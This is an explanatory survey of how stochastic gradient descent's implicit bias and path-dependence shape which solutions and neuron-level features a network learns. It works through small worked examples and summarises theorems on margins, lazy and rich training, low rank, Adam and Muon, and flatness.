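# Implicit bias and path-dependence of SGD, and how they shape the features a network learns

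## Background: how a network is trained and what its neurons can stand for

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training sets the weights from examples, nearly always with some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Most networks can fit their training examples in many different ways, and these solutions differ in their internal workings and in how they treat new inputs. The *implicit bias* of SGD is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though no explicit term in the training objective favours them. *Path-dependence* is the degree to which the outcome depends on the starting weights, the randomness in training and the early course of a run. Both matter when interpreting a trained network's individual neurons, because the data alone may not determine whether a neuron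 represents one recognisable thing or several.

### Training

A network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation.

The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Its *gradient* gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The *learning rate* scales the length of the move. Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every move would take too much computation, so SGD computes a noisy estimate of it from a small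 random *batch* of examples at each step.

A run also needs starting weights, the *initialisation*. These are random because two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights would receive identical gradients at every step and stay identical. The overall size of the starting weights is the *initialisation scale*. A random number generator produces the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the *seed* is the number that fixes its output. Two runs that differ only in their seeds have the same data, architecture and learning rate, but they start from different weights and see the examples in a different order.

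### A problem with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, w1 and w2, and the loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)². Any pair that adds up to 1, such as (1, 0) or (5, −4), brings the loss to zero. On a graph, these solutions form a straight line.

If gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, 2(w1 + w2 − 1), is −2, so both weights go up by 0.2. At (0.2, 0.2) the slope is −1.2 and both go up by 0.12. The steps keep shrinking and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5). The same procedure started from (0.4, 0) ends at (0.7, 0.3). The two slopes are always equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed, at 0 in the first run and 0.4 in the second.

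Gradient descent converges to the point on the line nearest to where it started. From (0, 0), it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though no term in the loss penalises large weights. This tendency to reach the nearest solution is an implicit bias. The two runs also show path-dependence, because they end at different solutions.

A training procedure can have a strong implicit bias without being path-dependent, meaning that it reaches the same solution from every starting point. Suppose the loss is changed to e^−(w1 + w2), which falls towards zero as the sum of the weights grows but never reaches it. Suppose also that the model is a classifier that uses the sign of a weighted sum of two inputs, so that only the direction of the weights affects its decisions. Both weights again rise by equal amounts at every step. By the time their sum is 10, a run from (0,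 0) has reached (5, 5) and a run from (0.4, 0) has reached (5.2, 4.8). As the weights keep growing, their ratio tends to 1 wherever the run began. Weights growing in a ratio of three to one would also bring the loss towards zero, but gradient descent never converges to that ratio from any starting point.

Large networks need a looser definition of path-dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines it as "the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of the training process", including its dynamics. When path-dependence is extremely high, what a network learns early varies from run to run, persists to the end of training and shapes everything learned later. When it is extremely low, runs end up alike, and mechanisms that form late replace the early ones. Hebbar and Hubinger also connect path-dependence to whether the bias of training has a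 closed form. If it does, one can predict which of two candidate networks training is more likely to produce by comparing them on a fixed property, such as the number of parts in their internal circuits. Otherwise, one must reason through training stage by stage.

That link is loose, as Hebbar and Hubinger more or less concede in a footnote to the post. In the two-weight problem, the rule can be stated in one line (go to the nearest solution), but the outcome still depends on the starting point. The definition also combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. Hebbar and Hubinger said they were mostly agnostic about which extreme is closer to the truth, and they expected the answer to vary by task and architecture.

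### Features and neurons

In this literature, a *feature* mostly means a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a wheel. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and humans have not. They leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that separately trained large networks learn the same features, which path-dependence puts in doubt. Toy experiments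 avoid this problem because the experimenter builds the features into the data.

A *monosemantic* neuron responds to one feature and a *polysemantic* neuron to several unrelated ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add a causal condition: two distinct concepts must each drive the neuron strongly, and intervening on its activation must alter the behaviour that goes with both. (Neuroscientists have a related term, *mixed selectivity*, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables.)

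Polysemantic neurons are not rare. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to use the language model GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of its predecessor GPT-2. Short descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. This figure suggests that few neurons have an obvious single meaning, though the other 98 per cent need not all be polysemantic, since a neuron can be hard to describe briefly for other reasons.

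### When a layer can rotate freely

For some layers, the question "what does this neuron represent?" has no good answer. For example, in a layer with two units, the activity of unit 1 might track whether a text is in French and that of unit 2 whether it mentions a dog. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees makes one unit carry (French − dog)/√2 and the other (French + dog)/√2. If the reverse rotation is built into the next layer's weights, and no nonlinear function acts on the units in between, the network's output is unchanged on every input. Both units look monosemantic before the rotation and polysemantic after it, but the network computes the same function, so neither description is more correct. Elhage and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that the model stays identical if any invertible matrix is applied to the activity and its inverse to the weights that follow.

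A ReLU between the layers removes this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately. For example, it turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activity by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the two networks compute different things. The axes of such a layer are therefore special directions, and the layer is said to have a *privileged basis*. The hidden units of a transformer's feedforward blocks have one, while word embeddings and the residual stream (the running sum to which all the layers of a transformer add their output) do not. A privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask what a neuron stands for, and it encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

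### The standard account of mixed neurons: shortage of room

*Superposition* is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer with n neurons has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each of many features its own direction, though this causes some *interference*, meaning that one active feature distorts the measured value of another. Some neurons in such a layer must help represent several features.

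Features can share a dimension with little error when they are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The layer stores the difference f1 − f2. A ReLU applied to that number recovers f1, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers f2. This fails only when both features are present, because the difference is then zero and both are read as absent. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². A layer that stores f1 alone and always outputs zero for f2 has an expected error of p. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half; at p = 0.05 the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The ReLU is essential here, because the best linear readout leaves half of the variance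 of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements. Their inputs were lists of synthetic features, each zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter list Wx and rebuilt it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and the loss weighted each feature's squared error by its importance. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

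Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated the dimensions of a layer as a budget. If the vector W_i stands for feature i, its *capacity* is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²,

where the sum runs over all features, i included. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, each member of an opposite pair of equal length has ½, and a feature that the network drops has 0. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum every feature that shares a dimension yields the same marginal return, so that moving a little capacity from one to another would not lower the loss. A feature important enough to yield more than that even with a whole dimension to itself gets the whole dimension, and a feature that yields less even at the start gets nothing.

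They solved one model exactly, a network whose neurons square their inputs. The result depends on the features' *kurtosis* k, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. If k is 3 (the value for a bell curve) or lower, each feature gets a full dimension or none. If k is above 3, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold that depends on how many dimensions are available. Sparser features have a higher kurtosis, which widens this range and leads to more sharing. For example, a feature that is absent nine times in ten and otherwise follows a bell curve has a kurtosis of 30, so the range runs from about 7 per cent of λ up to λ.

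### What the account leaves open

This explains much, including why mixing occurs with rare features of moderate importance. But the capacity calculation describes the best possible weights, which a training run may not reach. Even in the toy model with two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent surprisingly unreliable. To get clean results, they had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss.

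The account also does not determine which features share capacity with each other. Five independent features of equal importance and sparsity can be arranged around a pentagon in twelve different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. The loss is the same for all twelve, so only the initial weights and the random batches can determine which features end up as neighbours. The role of individual neurons is even less determined. The hidden layer of either toy model can be rotated without changing the output, so the capacities fix how much room each feature gets but not which neurons carry it. Scherlis and colleagues note that rotated features are a separate cause of polysemantic neurons, and set them aside.

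Neurons can also mix features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues use the 45-degree rotation to distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. After the rotation, each neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost, so there is no superposition. They define superposition as requiring overlapping feature directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated tolerance. A network that represents more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons, but toy networks with neurons to spare can develop them too. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders, which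 rewrite a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary of candidate features, can find interpretable features even without superposition, so finding such features does not show that superposition is present.

A privileged basis should discourage needless mixing of features in a neuron, but perhaps only weakly. If two features each appear independently in one input out of a hundred, they appear together in one out of ten thousand, so a neuron that fails to distinguish them only when both are present raises the loss very little. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* makes this argument and rates messy, nearly optimal solutions among the most likely alternatives to superposition as a source of mixed neurons. It acknowledges that it has no concrete demonstration in a real model and that superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of mixed neurons.

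## Theorems on which solution gradient descent reaches

In the two-weight problem, gradient descent stopped at the solution nearest to its start. The same rule holds for linear regression in general. Theorists have found several similar rules for classifiers and for networks with several layers, each under its own assumptions. The theorems determine less about where training ends as the models get closer to real networks.

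### Linear regression

Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples and can fit every example exactly. Gradient descent on the squared error then converges to the exact fit nearest to the starting weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for weights that start at zero. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so training only moves the weights along combinations of the input vectors. Any two exact fits make the same predictions on the training examples, so the difference between them is perpendicular to every input vector. The total change in the weights is therefore perpendicular to the set of exact fits, which means the weights end at the nearest one.

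The argument still holds with random batches, because the gradient of a batch is also a combination of input vectors. Starting from zero gives the same solution as adding a penalty on squared weights and shrinking that penalty to zero.

For example, with a single training input x = (2, 1) and target y = 2, every exact fit satisfies 2w1 + w2 = 2. If the weights start at zero, the gradient always points along (2, 1), so w1 grows twice as fast as w2 and training stops at (0.8, 0.4). Other training procedures end at different points on the line 2w1 + w2 = 2.

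### Linear classifiers and the maximum margin

Training data are often *linearly separable*, meaning that a classifier that uses the sign of a weighted sum can get every example right. The usual losses then keep falling as the weights grow, as in the two-weight classifier, and the direction of the weights is what matters. The *margin*, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training example, measures how good a direction is.

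Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin from any starting point. The theorem assumes linearly separable data, a small enough fixed learning rate, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. The weights after t steps are then

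w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The start affects only the remainder, whose share of the total shrinks to nothing.

The exponential tail explains why the examples closest to the boundary determine the direction. If two examples have outputs of 10 and 12, the second has e^−2, or about 14 per cent, as much weight in the gradient as the first. Doubling the weights raises the outputs to 20 and 24, and the share drops to 2 per cent. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary contribute, and a weight vector composed of those examples alone is the maximum-margin solution. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the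 same limit holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power, and for linear networks of any depth, but not for losses with heavier tails.

This is a case of strong implicit bias with no path-dependence, but only in the limit. The loss falls like 1/t, while for almost every dataset the error in the direction of the weights falls like 1/log t. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps, so a run that has taken a thousand steps needs a million in total to halve it and a trillion to halve it again. A classifier can therefore still depend on its starting weights long after it has fitted the data.

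### Homogeneous networks

The most general margin theorems concern *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A fully connected ReLU network without additive constants is homogeneous, and the power equals the number of layers. Here too, only the direction of the weights affects the decisions, so margins are best compared after scaling the whole weight vector to length 1.

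Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assumed an exponential-type loss and a network that at some point in training classifies every example correctly. They proved that from then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and that any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin, which are the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For finite steps, it requires a smooth network. The proof also excludes networks with additive constants.

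A point that satisfies the KKT conditions is always globally optimal in a linear model, but not necessarily in a deeper network, where the initialization can determine which of several such points gradient descent reaches. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this. Its output is ReLU(v1 · x) + ReLU(v2 · x), and it has two training examples, (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which should both get a positive output.

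- From v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (−1, 0), each neuron is active on one example only. Each grows along its own example and stays silent on the other. Scaled so that both outputs equal 1, the network ends at v1 = (0.4, 0.2) and v2 = (−0.4, 0.2), and the squared weights add up to 0.4.
- From v1 = (0, 1) and v2 = (0, −1), the first neuron is active on both examples and the second on neither. The second neuron has a zero gradient and never changes. The first grows along (0, 1) and serves both examples alone. Scaled in the same way, its squared weights add up to 1, and the second neuron's share shrinks to nothing.

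Both runs bring the loss towards zero and end at points that satisfy the KKT conditions. The normalised margin is about 1.58 in the first run and 1 in the second. Small changes to either run's starting weights do not alter the outcome, so the worse solution does not depend on the weights being perfectly balanced. The network with the larger margin uses one neuron per example, but the theorem also allows training to end with one neuron covering both examples.

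Slow convergence is also a problem here. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and with a fixed learning rate the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012. The network must also classify every example correctly, which excludes much of language modelling, because the same words can continue in different ways and no network can predict all of them.

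### Lazy and rich training

The scale of the starting weights can change the implicit bias. If a network starts with large weights, tiny relative changes to them may be enough to fit the data. Its output is then nearly a linear function of those changes, and training amounts to linear regression on fixed features set by the random initial weights. Theorists call this the *lazy* or kernel regime. In the *rich* regime, the network starts with small weights and must change a lot before it fits the data, and its hidden features adapt to the data. Neurons in a lazy network keep roughly the random mixtures of inputs they started with, so training can do little to make them monosemantic.

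The simplest model with both regimes is a *diagonal linear network*, in which each hidden unit is connected to a single input. In the version with positive weights, the effective weight on input i is w_i = u_i², and training adjusts u_i. The predictions are still a weighted sum of the inputs, and the exact fits in the example are still the points with 2w1 + w2 = 2. But the slope for u_i is now proportional to u_i itself, so a small weight moves slowly. Under gradient flow on half the squared error,

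w_i(t) = w_i(0) exp(4 x_i R(t)),

where R(t) is the error y − 2w1 − w2 accumulated over time. The inputs are 2 and 1, so whenever w2 has grown by a factor z, w1 has grown by z².

If both effective weights start at 0.25, training stops when 0.5z² + 0.25z = 2, which gives z ≈ 1.77 and weights of about (0.78, 0.44). If both start at 0.0001, z must reach about 99.7. The weight w2 then grows about a hundredfold to only 0.010, while w1 grows nearly ten-thousandfold to 0.995, so the model relies almost entirely on one input. This solution is close to (1, 0), the non-negative exact fit with the smallest sum of weights, whereas plain weights gave the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

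Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition. Their network gives each input two weights and uses the difference of their squares, β_i = w₊,i² − w₋,i², which allows negative effective weights and an initial output of zero. All the weights start at α. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit is the one with the smallest value of

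Q(β) = α² Σ_i q(β_i / α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares (the squared ℓ2 norm). For large z, q(z) grows almost in proportion to |z|, so a tiny α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), which favours solutions with many zeros. In the example with x = (2, 1), α = 1 already gives about (0.80, 0.39), close to the lazy limit, while α = 0.01 gives (0.995, 0.010).

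If only r of the d inputs matter, the ℓ1 solution generalises well from on the order of r log d examples, whereas the ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. But the ℓ1 solution is harder to reach. In the two-layer model, it can require an exponentially small α, and training takes longer to move away from zero. With three or more layers, a polynomially small α is enough. Woodworth and colleagues also experimented with deep nonlinear networks and found that standard initialisations were right on the edge of the lazy regime, so the lazy and rich limits serve more as reference points for practical networks than as descriptions of them.

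Besides the scale of the initialisation, the network's width and the balance between its layers also affect which solution gradient descent reaches. In a factorised linear model with k hidden units and random starting weights, Woodworth and colleagues found that the relevant quantity is the size of the initial output multiplied by √k, so a very wide network can be lazy even when its output starts near zero. Imbalance between the layers has a similar effect. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) describes each hidden unit by a number s, which is 0 when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal size and approaches 1 as one of them dominates. The effective scale is proportional to (1 + s²)/(1 − s²), so at s = 0.9 the network behaves as if its initial scale were almost ten times larger.

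These results also show that gradient descent does not always reach the solution nearest its starting point. In the example, the pair (u1, u2) nearest to the start at (0.5, 0.5) would give effective weights of about (0.79, 0.41), but training ends at (0.78, 0.44). Woodworth and colleagues proved more generally that distance in weight space does not give the right formula for this network, even though it has the correct limits at both extremes.

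Training is less path-dependent in the rich limit than in the lazy regime. In the lazy regime, the relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution, but in the rich limit every start without zero entries leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. This result may not extend to ordinary networks, because each unit of a diagonal network receives only one input by construction, so no unit can mix inputs and units never compete for the same feature. The theorem shows how training can settle on a few inputs, but not whether a neuron with access to all of them will come to rely on just one.

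### The bias towards low rank

Linear networks with full weight matrices allow such mixing. They multiply the input by a product of matrices, such as W = W2W1. The *rank* of W is the number of independent directions of the input that it uses. Researchers usually study this model on *matrix completion*, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. Many matrices agree with the known entries. Gradient descent on the factors, started near zero with small steps, tends to find one of low rank, even when neither the loss nor the architecture limits the rank.

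Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's *singular values* (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). This would be the matrix version of the ℓ1 result, and it holds in some special cases. But *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reported experiments in which the factorised models consistently did better than nuclear-norm minimisation and tended more strongly towards low rank. The paper suggested that no simple norm would describe the bias.

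Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2-by-2 matrix to show that getting closer to low rank can require larger norms. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry, a, is missing. Every completion has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. At a = 0, both singular values are 1 and the nuclear norm is at its minimum. At a = 10, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to rank 1. As a grows, the matrix approaches rank 1 while every norm goes to infinity.

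Training takes the second course for at least half of all random starts. When the factors start balanced, as the theorem assumes, gradient flow cannot change the sign of the product matrix's determinant. If the determinant starts positive, the top-left entry times the bottom-right one must therefore stay larger than the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1. As the bottom-right entry shrinks towards 0, the top-left entry has to grow without bound, so training does not minimise any norm. Razin and Cohen proposed that rank minimisation describes the outcome better, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) extends the theory to tensor factorisations, which correspond to a class of nonlinear networks.

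The example is a strong objection to norms as a complete explanation, but they can still be useful approximations. In matrix-completion experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, sufficiently small initialisations nearly minimised the nuclear norm and recovered the hidden matrix. The example also shows all-or-nothing path-dependence, because whether an entry must diverge depends on the sign of the initial determinant.

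Low rank implies little about individual neurons, because rotating the hidden layer of a linear network does not change W2W1 or its rank. A rank-1 network uses a single direction in its hidden layer, and that direction may be one neuron or an equal mixture of all of them.

### What changes with Adam and Muon

Most large networks are trained with variants of SGD that rescale the gradient. The most common is Adam, which keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the learning rate times −m/√v. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all the non-zero singular values of that average to 1, so every direction in the update has the same strength.

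The margin theorems depend on how an update rule measures the size of a step. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) covers *steepest descent*, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size in any chosen norm. In homogeneous networks, the limit again satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem, but with the weights measured in that norm. For a linear classifier trained on the single example (2, 1), plain gradient descent (the ℓ2 norm) ends in the direction (2, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time (the ℓ1 norm), ends in the direction (1, 0). Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, corresponds to the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest weight, and ends in the direction (1, 1).

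In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam, like sign descent, tends to KKT points of the ℓ∞ margin problem, extending earlier results for linear models. Muon tends to KKT points of a margin problem that measures the weights by the largest *spectral norm* (largest singular value) of any layer. The theorems assume a smooth network (which excludes the ordinary ReLU), gradient flow, a decaying learning rate, and weights whose direction converges to one with a positive margin. Their experiments agreed with the theory that the choice of optimiser determines which margin grows. An ℓ∞ bias favours many weights of similar size, which is nearly the opposite of the sparse solutions that small initial weights produce in diagonal networks.

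In practice, Adam adds a small constant to √v to avoid division by zero, which complicates this. Gradients vanish late in training, so the constant eventually dominates the denominator and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. An earlier theorem, which leaves out the running average of the gradient, keeps the constant and therefore gives an ℓ2 bias. Gronich and Vardi leave out the constant, arguing that it is usually negligible throughout a real run.

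Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, found the same effect in Muon for linear classifiers. Standard Muon divides the gradient matrix by its overall size plus 10^−7 and then applies a polynomial five times, rather than computing the singular values exactly. Once the gradient is very small, this procedure only multiplies it by a constant, and the weights end in the same direction as under gradient descent. When the only training example is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, idealised Muon gives both diagonal weights the same size, while standard Muon ends with a ratio of 2 to 1. Removing the 10^−7 does not by itself restore the spectral bias, because a fixed number of polynomial steps can lead to a direction that maximises neither the spectral nor the Frobenius margin. Letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of training time restores the bias for one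 common polynomial.

Both kinds of theorem are correct, but they describe different stages of training. The constant matters only once gradients have shrunk to about its size, and many runs stop long before that. For those runs, the theorems without the constant probably better describe the direction in which training pushes the weights, though the weights may not move far in that direction before training ends.

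### Rotated coordinates and special neurons

Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam also reaches a solution that depends on the choice of coordinates, which bears directly on single neurons. When the same problem is described in rotated coordinates, the gradient rotates along with the weights, so plain gradient descent takes the same steps, rotated, and ends at the same solution. This doesn't hold for Adam, because it divides each coordinate of its step by a running average of that coordinate's recent gradient magnitudes.

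In the regression example with x = (2, 1) and y = 2, the gradient for w1 is always twice the gradient for w2, but Adam divides each by its own typical size, which removes the factor of two. Starting from zero and without the small constant, Adam therefore moves both weights equally and ends at (0.67, 0.67). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the input becomes (2.12, −0.71). Adam again moves both weights by equal amounts, but with opposite signs, and ends at (0.71, −0.71), which is (1, 0) in the original coordinates. The data and the possible predictions are the same in both runs, but Adam spreads the weight evenly across the inputs in the first and puts all of it on one input in the second. Plain gradient descent reaches (0.8, 0.4) in the original coordinates both times.

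A transformer's architecture gives its residual stream no privileged basis. If the random starting weights also favour no direction in the stream, plain gradient descent is as likely to reach any given solution as the same solution with the stream rotated. Adam breaks this symmetry because its update depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Muon's update, like a plain gradient step, rotates with the coordinates.

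Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why single coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers even though the architecture gives them no special role. They ruled out layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activity) and limited numerical precision, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam's per-coordinate scaling of updates. If they are right, using Muon for the matrices that read from and write to the stream should weaken the effect. Their finding makes it more reasonable to examine single coordinates, but a coordinate that stands out because its values are unusually large can still combine several features.

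In layers with a ReLU, the neurons are special directions under any optimiser, so the margin theorems can distinguish a clean solution from a mixed one, as the network with two hidden neurons showed. Predicting what each neuron represents also requires knowing the best solution for the particular task. Theorists have found that solution for a few structured problems, such as modular addition.

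## What random batches and large steps add

Most of the theorems about nonlinear networks assume infinitely small steps along the gradient of the full training loss. Real training takes finite steps and computes each gradient from a random batch. Both differences can change which solution training reaches, and they mostly push it toward *flatter* solutions, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away.

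A model with two weights shows most of the effects. Its output is the product ab, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The solutions form a curve that includes (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). At each solution, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b², so (1, 1) is the flattest solution, with a curvature of 2.

### Finite steps

Gradient flow never changes a² − b² in this model, so from (2, 0) it ends at about (2.06, 0.49), where the curvature is 4.47. An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = ab − 1 is the current error, so each step makes the two weights slightly more equal in size. The final curvature is 4.42 with η = 0.1 and 3.65 with η = 0.4, where training ends near (1.83, 0.55).

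Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used the same model and derived a formula for any smooth loss L. Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights by

−η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

plus smaller terms, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A gradient step moves them by −η∇L alone. A flow that passes through the point where the step lands needs an extra term, −(η/2)H∇L, to cancel the second-order part. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is gradient flow on a modified loss:

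L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

The mismatch after one step is then of order η³ instead of η². The extra term is a penalty relative to gradient flow, not relative to the update rule. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the formula as a known answer to test a measurement method, and notes that comparing a full-batch step with −η∇L would leave a residual of zero.

The penalty vanishes wherever the gradient does, so the modified loss keeps the original's global and local minima. Barrett and Dherin conclude that finite steps do not help gradient descent escape from a local minimum, at least while the approximation holds. Finite steps do change the path of gradient descent, which can change which solution it reaches when the solutions are connected, as they are on the curve ab = 1.

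In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, higher learning rates led to flatter solutions that tolerated larger random changes to the weights. The learning rate has other effects too, so Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty explicitly when training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Test accuracy rose by more than 12 per cent, which supports the claim that the penalty itself can help. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of analysis to Adam and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient.

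### The batch version

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the formula to batches. If one pass through the data consists of m batches and L_k is the loss on batch k, the modified loss is

L̃ = L + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k‖²
 = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The last term in the modified loss penalises parameter values where the gradient varies between batches. For small batches, it is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. It is zero at any solution that fits every example, because every batch gradient is zero there. If the network cannot fit every example, a minimum of the original loss may not be a minimum of the modified loss.

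This formula describes the average over all orders in which SGD could see a fixed set of batches. This averages out differences between seeds, so the formula is relevant to implicit bias but hardly to path-dependence. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a version for individual steps, in which each step penalises the gradient norm of its own batch.

The proof also requires ηm to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. Their best learning rate on CIFAR-10 was 2^−6 with batches of 32. With 50,000 training images, ηm was about 24. The theorem does not cover such a run, so the evidence for the formula at practical settings comes from their experiments.

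One of these experiments used a learning rate too small to produce much implicit penalty and added the penalty explicitly. The best coefficient was 2^−6, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. Another experiment took n small steps on each batch. To first order in the learning rate, this has the same effect as one large step and keeps the same batch noise, but it shrinks the finite-step penalty by a factor of n. With the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent at n = 1 to 88.8 per cent at n = 16. This suggests that the benefit came more from the finite length of the steps than from the amount of noise.

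Under the batch version of the formula, unlike the full-batch one, SGD can escape a local minimum at which some examples remain unfitted. In the lecture *Towards Understanding the Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, Beneventano (2024) showed a network trained to fit five points arranged in a W. Gradient descent settled in a poor local minimum. When SGD started from that minimum, it oscillated for a while and then dropped to a solution that fitted all five points. It escaped sooner when each pass used every example once than when it drew every batch afresh from the full dataset.

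### The edge of stability

Both formulas fail when the learning rate η is large enough to make the weights oscillate. On a bowl-shaped loss ½Sx², a gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature S exceeds 2/η, that factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that successful training usually reaches this threshold. They trained networks with the full-batch gradient and tracked the *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The loss moved up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

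Avoiding this regime would make training much slower. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of one standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5.

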